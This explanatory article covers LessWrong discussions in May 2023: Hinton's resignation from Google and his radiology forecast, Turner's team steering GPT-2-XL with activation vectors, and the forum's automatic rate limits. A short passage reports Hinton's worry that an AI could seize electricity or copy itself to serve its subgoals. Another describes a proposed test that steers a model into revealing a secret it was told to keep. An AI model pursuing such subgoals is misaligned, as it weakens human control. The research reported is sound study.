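# LessWrong in May 2023: Hinton's departure from Google, the extinction statement, activation steering and rate limits

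## The forum in spring 2023 and the news that Hinton had left Google

LessWrong is an internet forum where people publish and discuss essays on human rationality and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2009. By 2023, Lightcone Infrastructure, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, led by Oliver Habryka, was running the site. Much research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, appears on the forum before it becomes a formal paper, and some never does.

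Anyone may open an account, write posts and comment on other people's. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the net total is the item's karma. A user's karma is the net total over everything they have written. A strong vote counts for several ordinary ones and carries more weight if the voter has more karma, so long-standing members have more influence over what others see first. The same team opened the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a narrower site for technical work. Its members join by invitation, and their posts also appear on LessWrong, where everyone else can reply.

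AI risk had been a specialist worry for most of the forum's life, but in March 2023 it became news. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter, which asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. On 29 March Yudkowsky argued in TIME magazine that six months was far too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. By then, new users were arriving at LessWrong in large numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, perhaps the most eminent researcher in the field, still worked at Google and had not signed the pause letter.

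### Hinton's resignation and his correction

Hinton, then 75, was a vice president and engineering fellow at Google. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, lists the work he is known for. He helped popularise backpropagation, which trains a neural network by passing its output error back through the layers and adjusting each connection to reduce it. He invented dropout, a technique for reducing overfitting, and led the development of AlexNet, the 2012 network that transformed image classification. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

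On 1 May 2023 Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that Hinton had resigned so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and that part of him regretted his life's work. Hinton no longer believed, as he once had, that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He told Metz that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, but that Microsoft had since added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and Google was now racing to release the same kind of product.

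On Twitter the same day, Hinton objected to Metz's implication that he had left in order to criticise Google. He wrote that he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly". Metz's reading had some basis, since Hinton had told him that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit. But Hinton was correcting the account of his motive and Google's conduct, not what he had said about the race. A commentator for the IET, the British-based engineering institution, thought his reason was sensible, because when a senior employee of a giant AI company takes political and moral positions on AI, people will always ask whom he is speaking for. Google parted from him on good terms. The Canadian Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google* (2023) carried a statement in which the company's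 chief scientist, Jeff Dean, praised his "foundational breakthroughs". Hinton also told MIT Technology Review that another reason for leaving was that he had become too old for technical work.

### The thread on LessWrong

The LessWrong user Adam Shai (2023) posted the Times report that day, together with Hinton's correction, in *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*. Shai added one line of comment, saying it was already apparent that Hinton thought AI could be dangerous, but that the resignation seemed significant.

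Hinton had told Metz that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. One commenter under Shai's post wrote that Hinton was among the few people who definitely could not say this. The commenter gave no argument, but there are some on both sides. Few researchers believed in neural networks when Hinton took them up as a graduate student in 1972, and a small field loses more when one researcher stays away. On the other hand, LeCun and Bengio shared his prize for work on the same family of ideas. The excuse is probably sound if it means that deep learning would have arrived eventually, but much weaker if it means that it would have arrived as soon. For people who think that safety research is short of time, even a few years' delay would have been worth having.

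Another commenter wrote that Hinton had suddenly become the most credible public voice on AI risk, and that people in the alignment community should contact him to coordinate messaging. Someone replied that Yudkowsky had done so almost immediately, on Twitter. The first commenter did not know whether Hinton had accepted the offer or even seen the tweet, and wanted a more active approach.

Nobody in the exchange asked whether coordination might reduce the independence that Hinton had just resigned to gain, or said how his support would be useful. A contributor raised the second question on the forum in October 2024, after Hinton had won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics. In *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the contributor asked whether people cited Hinton because he persuades the public, because he persuades elites,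 or because his worry is itself strong evidence. The 2023 proposal requires only that the public listen to him. Counting his worry as evidence requires that expertise in building neural networks carry over to forecasting their effects on society, which is much less certain.

Hinton's earlier statements suggest that he was already worried about controlling AI in 2015. A commenter quoted a New Yorker article from that year in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Hinton why he continued research that he thought might end badly. "The prospect of discovery is too sweet," Hinton replied, echoing the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on the atomic bomb. When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton compared it to a child controlling its parents, and said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. The commenter concluded that Hinton "seems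 to be more responsible now!" By 2023 he had changed his mind about how soon the problem would matter and what he was prepared to do about it.

A commenter in the thread also excerpted Hinton's MIT Technology Review interview, in which he discussed the problem of control. He reasoned that some subgoals help a system achieve almost any goal. One is getting more energy, which a machine could do by rerouting electricity to its own chips. Another is making more copies of itself. A machine could pursue these subgoals even if nobody had built it with bad intentions.

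### The radiology forecast

Hinton's record as a forecaster mattered to how much weight his opinion should carry, and one reader asked whether anyone knew of predictions he had made about AI. Another could think of only one, from 2016, when Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

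Kawthalkar's *Should I have become a radiologist?* dates the remark to 24 November 2016, when Kawthalkar was a third-year radiology trainee. People disagree about how seriously Hinton meant it. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that Hinton spoke with extraordinary confidence and that neither Bengio nor Rich Sutton, who were on stage with him, objected. West's *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, treats it as closer to an offhand remark or a hope. Hinton now remembers the occasion as "just a lecture at a hospital".

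The commenter who supplied the quotation proposed a test based on it, that by November 2026 deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, leaving aside any legal requirement for a trained physician. That is a harder test than Hinton's words imply, since a system can beat radiologists at reading scans without being able to do the rest of their work. Someone made this point in a reply but overstated it by claiming that radiology is mostly image-guided surgery, which only some radiologists perform. Another commenter thought the bet was mostly won on the technical side but already lost on the social side. This person wrote that deep learning did better than the average radiologist on many tasks, yet in 2023 there was no sign that the pressure on radiologists was easing, least of all in Canada with its ageing population. Ophthalmologists had likewise used the time deep learning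 saved them to do more work. The commenter offered a friendly wager, and the answer was "No; I agree with you."

The test date has now passed, and Hinton was largely right about how accurately AI would read images, at least by the later of his two dates. Knowable Magazine reported in 2026 that AI tools interpret some images as well as trained radiologists and sometimes better, and that about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration were for radiology. However, this evidence covers individual tasks, and a higher average score does not make the human reader redundant. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives a hypothetical case in which a tool detects 95 per cent of the nodules on chest scans and radiologists detect 90 per cent. Out of 1,000 nodules, the tool would miss 50. If the radiologist's misses were unrelated to the tool's,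 the radiologist would catch 45 of those 50, and together they would find 995.

In the 2023 thread, a commenter had quoted An Tang, a Montreal radiologist, who likewise said that a doctor and an algorithm together would beat either alone because they make different mistakes. But the two readings are no longer independent once the doctor has seen the algorithm's answer. Knowable Magazine cites a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when shown incorrect AI predictions. Combining the two can work, but it takes training and monitoring that many physicians lack. More than a quarter of respondents to a 2026 American Medical Association survey had received no training in AI.

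On employment, the forecast failed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, collected the American figures:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Active radiologists | up about 10% in ten years |
| Average salary, 2025 | $571,000, up 9% in a year |
| Open job postings, May 2026 | 7,469, of which 1,470 had stood open for more than 60 days |
| Caseload, 2018 to early 2025 | up 25% |

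Hinton's advice turned out worse than his prediction. Radiology residencies often last five or six years, so a student who followed it and skipped radiology in 2017 would otherwise have joined the workforce by about 2023, during a shortage.

It is harder to settle why radiologists kept their jobs, and the answer determines what the case implies for other occupations. West's explanation is that the law does not let patients use AI in place of a human radiologist or let providers bill for it, and that malpractice insurance does not cover it. If he is right, radiology is a poor guide to jobs without such protection. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, points to the variety of tasks in the job. Radiologists also consult with other doctors and monitor patients, and when software takes over one task they spend more time on the others.

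Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician performs the final read. That legal requirement explains why a doctor must sign off on scans, but not why there are so many more of them. Part of the growth comes from an older and better-insured population, and part from AI, which has made imaging cheaper and faster. The 2023 commenter's test set legal requirements aside, so radiologist headcounts alone cannot settle it. The test is still not met, because no AI system does the consultations and hands-on procedures.

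Hinton has since accepted most of this. In a June interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called it a bad prediction. He said demand for health care is elastic, so cheaper readings lead to more scans, much as the commenter had argued from ophthalmology. Hinton had also known too little about the job, because he based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who did not particularly like people and only interpreted scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, and says he does not know whether there will be fewer radiologists.

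### Hinton's public role since

In May 2023, people on Twitter pressed Hinton for a date, and he was more careful than he had been in 2016. He predicted that AI would overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". Later that month he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit.

Much of Hinton's recent commentary has been about jobs, which already concerned him when he resigned. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*, reported that he thought tech companies' spending on AI could pay off only if AI replaced human labour. In December 2025 he predicted that AI would gain the ability to replace many other jobs during 2026, according to Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get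 even better*. By August 2026 he was predicting mass unemployment, according to Fore (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*, though he added that nobody has any idea what will happen in ten years.

The radiology episode has influenced how Hinton argues. In the June interview he distinguished work for which demand grows as it gets cheaper from work for which it does not. He put call centres in the second group and said AI will replace all of their workers. His interviewer replied that in customer service, too, staff relieved of routine questions were spending longer on the remaining calls. If that pattern holds, Hinton may be repeating the mistake about radiology that he had just explained.

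Hinton vouched for Google's conduct when he left. By contrast, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's CAIS newsletter, "AISN #81". David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month in "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

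## Steering GPT-2-XL by adding activation vectors

In mid-May 2023, a team led by the alignment researcher Alex Turner reported on LessWrong that they could change what a language model writes by adding numbers to its internal state while it runs. The model was GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Given the prompt "I hate you because", it continued with an insult. When the team added what they called a "Love" vector, without retraining the model or rewording the prompt, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

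Turner's co-authors were Monte MacDiarmid, David Udell, Lisa Thiergart and Ulisse Mini. By March 2026 their post, *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector*, had 439 karma and 98 comments, according to Thiergart's profile. Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, called it the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen. On 25 May he edited his comment to say that RLHF, which trains a model on human ratings of its answers, was more impressive in what it could get systems to do, though he still thought editing activations had opened up more promising directions.

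### How activation addition works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. GPT-2-XL does this with 48 layers in sequence. At each token position it keeps a list of 1,600 numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. Part of each layer, called attention, carries information from earlier positions to later ones. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations.

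Activation addition changes the stream partway through. In the team's main "Love" demonstration the steps were:

1. Run the model on the prompt "Love" and store the residual stream just before layer 6.
2. Do the same for "Hate" and subtract the result from the "Love" activations. The difference is the steering vector.
3. Multiply the steering vector by a coefficient, in this case 5.
4. Run the model on "I hate you because", add the scaled vector to the first few positions just before layer 6, and let the remaining layers finish as usual.

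Let *f* stand for the layers before the injection point, *g* for the layers after it, *x* for the prompt and *c* for the coefficient. The ordinary output is *g*(*f*(*x*)), and the steered output is

*g*(*f*(*x*) + *c*[*f*(Love) − *f*(Hate)]).

To illustrate the arithmetic, the team pretended that the stream holds one number per position instead of 1,600. They took the prompt " wedding", with a space in front so that GPT-2 reads the word as a single token. It fills two positions because the software puts a marker before every prompt. Just before layer 6, the value is −10 at the marker and 36 at " wedding", so the steering vector is [−10, 36]. They added this vector to the first two of the four positions in the prompt "I love dogs". With a coefficient of 1, the value at the marker falls by 10 and the value at "I" rises by 36, from 20 to 56. The values at "love" and "dogs" don't change at first,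 but attention carries the effect to them in later layers. With a coefficient of 2, the additions are −20 and 72, and the value at "I" rises to 92.

The −10 disappears when the steering vector comes from a pair of prompts. Activations at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones, so the marker at the start has the same activations in every prompt, and they cancel in the subtraction. Pairing also worked better in practice. Adding "Love" on its own, with a coefficient of 10, produced rather unloving text, and even subtracting the activations of a blank space helped.

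The idea came from the team's earlier work on a small network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. Turner's team ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and called the difference in activations the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector in later runs made the network behave as if the cheese were not there, but adding it did little. The team made a "top-right vector" in the same way, using mazes with and without an extra path to the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it did little. Both vectors also worked in other mazes, and the team could apply them together.

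### Weddings, shipping and restaurant reviews

Striking completions are easy to cherry-pick, so the team also measured whether steering damaged the model. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is usually defined as the exponential of the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always split its probability evenly among 20 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 20.

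The team asked GPT-4 to summarise recent trends in the wedding and shipping industries. They split the summaries into sentences and ran each one through GPT-2-XL with and without a vector made by subtracting the activations for a space from those for " weddings". They divided the steered perplexity by the normal one, so a ratio below 1 means steering made the text easier to predict. They scored sentences separately because the few positions disturbed by the vector would barely affect the score of a long essay, which would have made the method look better than it was.

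The vector's effect depended heavily on the layer where it was injected. Injections before layer 9 made the shipping sentences noticeably harder to predict, and late injections had little effect. Between layers 10 and 17, the vector made wedding sentences easier to predict without making shipping sentences harder to predict. Two other unrelated texts, a description of Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread, showed the same pattern as the shipping sentences.

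Perhaps the vector merely slips an extra word into the prompt. To check, the team compared an injection before layer 16 with an unmodified GPT-2-XL that read " weddings" in front of each sentence:

| Intervention | Perplexity ratio, wedding sentences | Perplexity ratio, shipping sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| Word placed in front | 0.890 | 1.132 |

Both interventions helped the model with wedding text by about the same amount, but the extra word made it 13 per cent worse on shipping text, while the vector did not. This is good evidence that the two interventions are different, but as the team acknowledged, it does not show that steering beats prompting, because people who want text about weddings would not prompt a model with one stray word.

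Results for a single prompt, "I'm excited because I'm going to a", also suggested that the steering was well targeted. It made " wedding" the most likely next token. The team then calculated how much each token contributed to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. The token " wedding" contributed 0.781, and the next largest contributor, the first piece of "bridal", only 0.024.

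The results for restaurant reviews were less clear. The team took 100 negative, 100 neutral and 100 positive Yelp reviews of one Las Vegas buffet and steered with " worst" minus a space. As the team had hoped, perplexity fell most on sentences from negative reviews and least on those from positive ones. But from about layer 4 onwards it fell on all three groups, apparently because the vector made restaurant reviews in general more likely, especially negative ones.

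The first of two controls showed that the effect of the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector depends on its direction and not just its length. The team drew random vectors and scaled them to the same length. At a coefficient of 1, the random vector made no visible difference. At a coefficient of 10, it shifted the content somewhat (GPT-2-XL began to refer to Shrek with female pronouns), but the text was as coherent as before. The anger vector at that coefficient is nearly ten times as long as the residual stream it is added to, so it is surprising that the model still wrote sentences at all. Across dozens of prompts, the anger vector changed the next-token probabilities less than the random one did.

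The other control used embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer has processed them. If steering only inserted words, the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" should steer as well as the activations from layer 20. The team added their difference before layer 20 and saw no extra anger. However, this comparison was not quite fair, because the stream grows as it passes through the model, so an embedding is small next to the stream at layer 20. Earlier that month Turner and Stefan Heimersheim had posted measurements that put the growth in GPT-2-XL at about 4.5 per cent per layer, or roughly eightfold over 48 layers. A better test used activations from before layer 2, magnified about 2.9 times to make up for this growth. These made the text angrier, but less so than the layer-20 vector. The layers in between seem to compute something that steering depends on, although the team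 judged the anger by reading the completions.

### Where it failed

For most examples, the team showed the best of three completions. For the opening "Love" example, they showed the best of thirty because they wanted a striking change without profanity. They disclosed this and published the code, but examples selected this way don't show how often the method produces such effects.

The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL speak French, without finding one. "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" produced English nonsense in which an "appelle" was a mare. A commenter later reported success with sentences that start in English and switch to French at different points, so the team's attempts probably failed because of the prompts they chose. But they had no rule for choosing prompts. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, while nearly the same pair in lower case had little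 effect, though the two vectors were similar in length. Slightly rewording the prompts for a vector that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also made it work much less well.

The team could get GPT-2-XL to bring up a subject, but they could not get it to follow a conditional instruction. When they tried to make it add a special phrase after the word "goose", a passage about birds in New York's parks turned into gibberish.

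Adding a wedding vector later in the prompt produced more wedding words, but adding it at the end often broke the grammar where the prompt met the completion. Across 100 completions, the average number of wedding words was 0.70 with the vector at the front, 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end. The grammar broke because the last position produces the first new token, so the model has no chance to recover.

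The team could not explain some effects of the coefficient's size. At layer 16, the " weddings" vector began to damage the model above a coefficient of 3, and they conceded that some of their demonstrations probably damaged it too, because they used larger coefficients. Yet "Anger" minus "Calm" still gave readable text at 2,000, while "I talk about weddings constantly" minus its negation wrecked the output at 100.

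Part of the explanation is LayerNorm, which rescales the stream to a fixed length before each step of GPT-2's computation. Once the steering vector is far longer than the original stream, lengthening it further changes almost nothing. This explains how a coefficient of 2,000 can be harmless, but not why one of 100 was harmful. Two other explanations came without experiments. One commenter guessed that the two wedding sentences are so close in meaning that their difference is something unnatural. In another exchange, someone concluded that a huge coefficient should do no harm if later positions don't need the information it overwrites. This fits both cases well, because the anger vector covers only a couple of positions, while the wedding sentences cover most of the prompt.

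### Linear features and goals

Turner's team took their results as evidence that GPT-2-XL represents features such as anger linearly, meaning as directions in its 1,600-dimensional stream. Researchers often look for such directions with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a feature from the activations. A probe can succeed even if the model never uses that information. Steering is stronger evidence that the model does use it, because the output changes only if later layers respond to the added vector. But the difference between two prompts can contain many features, and the team cautioned that there need not be a single "wedding" direction.

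Turner was 75 per cent confident that adding only some of the vector's 1,600 numbers would not work. But the number of wedding words rose fairly smoothly with the share added, and for one prompt the first 1,120 numbers worked better than all 1,600. A commenter who works with high-dimensional geometry replied that two random vectors in so many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, while a truncated vector stays close to the original. The commenter estimated in their head that removing half the numbers gives an angle of 60 degrees. The angle is actually about 45 degrees, because its cosine is √0.5, which strengthens the argument. With 70 per cent of the numbers kept, it is about 33 degrees. The geometry explains why part of the vector works, but not why it worked better than the whole. Another commenter suspected that the full vector had overshot, and suggested testing this by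 varying the coefficient and the share together.

More ambitiously, the team suggested that activation addition could change the goals a network pursues. Turner drew on shard theory, the view that a trained network has many values, activated by different situations, rather than one overall goal. If that is right, the goal in force at a given moment is part of the network's activations and could be changed by editing them. Turner thought a "be helpful" vector would work if the network had already learned to be helpful, some direction triggered that behaviour without disrupting the rest, and someone found two prompts that differed mainly along that direction. He expected finding the prompts to be the hard part. The team also acknowledged that the method might produce only minor changes of style.

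The tests on GPT-2-XL measured topic and sentiment, not goals, so the evidence about goals comes from the mazes, and it can be interpreted in another way. Under the team's earlier post on the top-right vector, a commenter suggested that the vector changes the network's perception of the maze and not its values. A network with a fixed goal of going up and to the right would head for the corner if the vector made it perceive a path leading further that way. In October 2023 the team reported that, across about 5,000 mazes, a few features of each maze predicted whether the network would go for the cheese or the corner. They saw this as a sign of several context-dependent goals. But a network with fixed goals and altered perceptions could be just as predictable, so the finding does not rule out the commenter's explanation.

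Kwa was enthusiastic, but he objected to the project's earlier name, "algebraic value editing", because nobody knows what a model's values are. Turner answered that he had dropped the name for that reason. Kwa also doubted that adding a "be nice" vector to a system that could build nanotechnology would make it safe. Turner described a more direct test, suggested by Tristan Hume, in which researchers would tell a capable model to keep a secret, then add an "I can't keep secrets" vector and see whether it reveals the secret. He gave a competent team a 65 per cent chance of managing this within eight months.

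### The argument over novelty

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, who posts as Dan H, asked for a fuller account of related work. He had in mind task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had published in December 2022. They finetuned a model on a task, subtracted its old weights from its new ones, and used the difference to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Habryka replied that the post already cited about ten works, much of which Hendrycks had missed because of a formatting break. Another commenter pointed out that task arithmetic requires a lot of training, while a steering vector takes almost none. Hendrycks then asked whether steering vectors performed worse, but the post included no experiment comparing the two methods.

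Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley who posts as jsteinhardt, thought the forum was quibbling with Hendrycks instead of engaging with him. He saw all these methods as variations on one idea, finding a direction by training or averaging and then shifting a model's weights or activations along it. Researchers on image models had been doing this for years. Tom White's "smile vector" of 2016, for example, makes a generated face smile. Steinhardt concluded that the team had "adapted some well-explored ideas" and that calling activation addition a new way of interacting with language models could mislead readers.

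The criticism is fair when applied to the post's more excited passages, but the team's formal claim was narrower. They wrote that Subramani and colleagues had already steered a smaller GPT-2 with added vectors in 2022, and claimed only to be the first to steer a language model this way without using optimisation to find the vectors. After the criticism, Turner added a paragraph on task arithmetic. He also thanked jsteinhardt and said the comment would probably improve the paper the team was preparing.

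### Steering on larger models

That paper came out in August 2023 as *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization* and is now titled *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). The current abstract reports state-of-the-art results at turning negative text positive and at making text less toxic, on models including OPT and LLaMA-3. Meta released LLaMA-3 in April 2024, so those results come from a later revision and weren't available during the May 2023 discussion.

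Single prompt pairs were unreliable, so in December 2023 Nina Panickssery and colleagues averaged over many. Their method, contrastive activation addition, uses questions with two possible answers, one of which shows a behaviour such as sycophancy. They took the average difference in activations between the two answers and added it at every position after the user's prompt. This changed the behaviour of Llama 2 chat models, even when combined with finetuning or a written instruction. However, both GPT-4 and human raters rated the text lower in quality when the coefficients were large.

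Other researchers found similar side effects. Cooper Stickland and colleagues reported that steering worsened answers to complex questions, in some cases by as much as if the model had originally been trained with half the computing power. Von Rütte and colleagues found that it raised perplexity on high-quality conversations. The clean result for weddings and shipping in 2023 therefore came under favourable conditions, with one simple topic, a modest coefficient and a well-chosen layer.

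*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) made the sort of comparison that Hendrycks wanted. It tested prompting, finetuning and several ways of steering through activations on two small open models from Google's Gemma 2 family. A language model graded each output on whether it expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Prompting did best, followed by finetuning. Steering with an average difference in activations, the tested method most similar to Turner's, did much worse than both, though the same differences were very good at detecting whether a concept was present in a text. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, were not competitive at steering or detection.

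Prompting is therefore a better way than steering to get a model to write about a given subject. The benchmark, which Wu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year, is weaker evidence about traits such as honesty, which a model may not adopt just because a prompt requests them. It also doesn't undermine the 2023 post's interpretability argument, since a prompt that works reveals little about how the model represents what it was asked for.

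## Limits on how often low-karma users could post

The argument over activation addition stayed technical because most participants knew the field. That spring, LessWrong's moderators worried that newcomers would bury such discussions. Google Analytics showed that traffic had doubled in a year, and one moderator was downvoting many more posts than before. Many of the new users cared about AI but had no attachment to the forum's standards of argument. After Yudkowsky's TIME article, some came to call members doomsday cultists.

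Every day the moderators looked over about 20 posts and comments from newer users, which took about 20 minutes, or some 120 hours a year. Raymond Arnold, a member of Habryka's team who posts as Raemon, found it tiring to keep deciding what was acceptable. But the daily workload was modest, and the case for limits depends more on the attention that comments take from readers. Raemon guessed that each comment uses up attention worth about a fifth of a karma point. By that estimate, 100 comments that earn 10 points in total would use up attention worth 20.

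The moderators expected newcomers to have absorbed the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, which total more than half a million words. A commenter who also worked in academia found this hilarious, because LessWrong members routinely reinvent concepts that academics already have. A moderator answered that members can explain the basics to a few newcomers, but not to so many that they would be overwhelmed. This justifies having some filter, but it doesn't address the commenter's other point, that people who have never read the Sequences may know useful things that members don't.

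### From manual approval to automatic limits

By 4 April 2023 Raemon had announced stricter moderation in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. He wrote that within a day or so, users would need a minimum karma, probably between 1 and 10, to vote, and a new user's comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. In the comments he compared a first post to a university admissions essay. He advised people whose posts on AI were not good enough to read for about 16 hours, think for about 4 and then write up the result. He also suggested default limits of one comment a day and one post a week, which would loosen as a user gained upvotes.

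On 20 April another moderator, Ruby, explained why the standard had to depend on the number of newcomers. At any given level of skill, moderators can only reject fewer good posts by accepting more bad ones. The forum can absorb those bad posts when few people are arriving, but Ruby thought it safer to reject too much when many are. The team had just begun rejecting first posts and comments that raised introductory questions about AI, and sent those users to open threads for beginners. It also planned a public page of rejected submissions so that anyone could check the moderators' decisions.

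Raemon made the general case for rate limits in the second half of April. A ban is so drastic that moderators hesitate to use it, he argued, and a rate limit gives them something milder. He had three uses in mind:

- slowing down a heated thread, for instance to one comment an hour, so that a moderator's warning has some force
- restricting users who keep causing trouble, while leaving them a chance to improve
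- starting every new user on a low limit, which a few upvotes would remove

Vladimir Nesov, a long-standing member, had already objected to low default limits. He wanted the team to test any such rule on the early comments of good contributors who had joined in the previous three or four years, and to drop the rule if it would have blocked more than a handful of those comments. Raemon replied that the team had done some testing of this kind, and that some good users had received downvotes at the start. He guessed that a limit would have delayed them by a day or so. The testing could not confirm his guess, because these users had joined without such a limit, and nobody knows how many would have given up under one.

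In the New User's Guide, published in May, Ruby told newcomers that moderators wanted a first submission to have a clear introduction, show a grasp of the basics of rationality and take account of existing arguments on the subject. They held submissions about AI to a higher standard. Raemon then announced the automatic limits in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, apparently in June.

In May, moderators were approving newcomers by hand and rejecting some of them. They were also setting rate limits on individual users, as they had been able to do for some months. If a fairly new user averaged less than 1.5 karma per comment over the last 20, a moderator read the comments and, if they seemed poor, usually limited the user to one comment a day. The average included the author's automatic vote for each comment, so the threshold was roughly half a point per comment from other people. The default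 limit for all newcomers was still a proposal. Raemon had expected to introduce it soon, but other work had delayed it. He wrote in the announcement that he had been checking the new measures against current users for "the past month or so", so testing probably began in May.

### How the automatic limits work

Besides a user's total karma, the software uses three numbers. Recent karma is the net vote on the user's last 20 posts and comments, leaving out the user's own votes. Last month's karma is the same total, but counts only the items among those 20 that are less than 30 days old. The third number is how many different people have downvoted the user's recent work. Raemon included it so that one angry person or a small clique could not silence anyone.

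*Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* now lists the rules as they stood on 25 January 2025. These are the limits on comments:

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | 3 a day |
| Total karma −1 or less | 1 a day |
| Recent karma 1 or less, total karma below 2,000 | 3 a day |
| Recent karma −1 or less, at least 3 downvoters | 1 an hour |
| Recent karma −5 or less, at least 4 downvoters | 1 a day |
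| Recent karma −15 or less, at least 4 downvoters, total karma 500 or less | 1 every 3 days |
| Last month's karma −30 or less, at least 5 downvoters, total karma −1 or less | 1 a week |

Posts have similar limits. New users can publish two a week, users with negative total karma can publish one every two weeks, and the strictest limit is one every four weeks. Most of the limits based on recent karma don't apply to comments on a user's own posts, but the hourly limit does, because Raemon wanted it to interrupt heated arguments wherever they happened.

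Suppose that 18 of a user's last 20 comments have +2 karma each, and the other two, which took the unpopular side of a controversy, have −19 each. The user's recent karma is 36 − 38 = −2. If their total karma is below 2,000, they can post at most three comments a day, however few people downvoted them. If at least three people did, they must also wait an hour between comments. A single strong downvote can take away another three points, which would bring recent karma to −5. If at least four people had then downvoted the user, the limit would drop to one comment a day.

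A commenter who worked through a similar case called the thresholds arbitrary, since 18 of the 20 comments had been well received. They suggested adding up the square roots of the scores, so that a few extreme results would count for less. In the example, this gives about 25.5 for the good comments and −8.7 for the bad ones, a clearly positive total. In April another reader had suggested using the median, which here is +2. Someone had agreed at the time that one heavily downvoted comment should not trigger a limit. But the team chose a plain sum, so one such comment can trigger a limit if the user's other comments have scored close to zero.

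The rules were harsher in 2023. An early critic of the announcement quoted limits of one comment every three days and one a week. Neither limit then depended on total karma, so a well-regarded member could be restricted after one run of downvotes. Raemon later added a note that the escalating limits now apply only to users with negative total karma, because the team could not otherwise avoid restricting people who didn't deserve it. However, the list below the note still includes limits that can apply to users with positive karma, such as one comment a day at a recent karma of −5, and Raemon admitted that his explanation was poor.

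The post confused at least one reader, who complained of a limit that matched none of the published criteria. The reader later found on the site's moderation page that the cause was a cap of three comments a day for users whose last 20 contributions had earned less than 2 karma. The post had included this rule, with the threshold written as "1 or less".

### Whether a limit amounts to a ban

Gerald Monroe had nearly 900 comments and nearly 1,000 karma when he was limited to one comment a day in April 2023. A moderator wrote to him on 7 April that most people did not seem to find his comments helpful enough. Ruby criticized him for objecting to the TIME article by saying that the dangers might not happen, and said he should have stated how probable he thought they were. Ruby also told him that "the rate limit is your warning".

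Monroe replied on the forum that this was effectively a ban. New users faced no such limit yet, so he would have been better off opening a second account and earning a little karma with it. Habryka warned him that moderators would permanently ban anyone who did that. Monroe also pointed to 99 of his comments that had more than 5 karma. Raemon apologised for not explaining how the limit might end, but defended the decision. Monroe's last 20 comments averaged 0.9 karma including his own votes, so on balance other people had downvoted them.

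Monroe was measuring his whole record, while Raemon was measuring only the latest part of it. Recent comments better predict what someone will write next week, but they are more likely to come from a single quarrel. Some of Monroe's came from a heated argument about pausing AI development. Another user asked the moderators to shorten his wait to two hours at most, because few others on the forum shared his view that the way to build advanced AI is fairly obvious.

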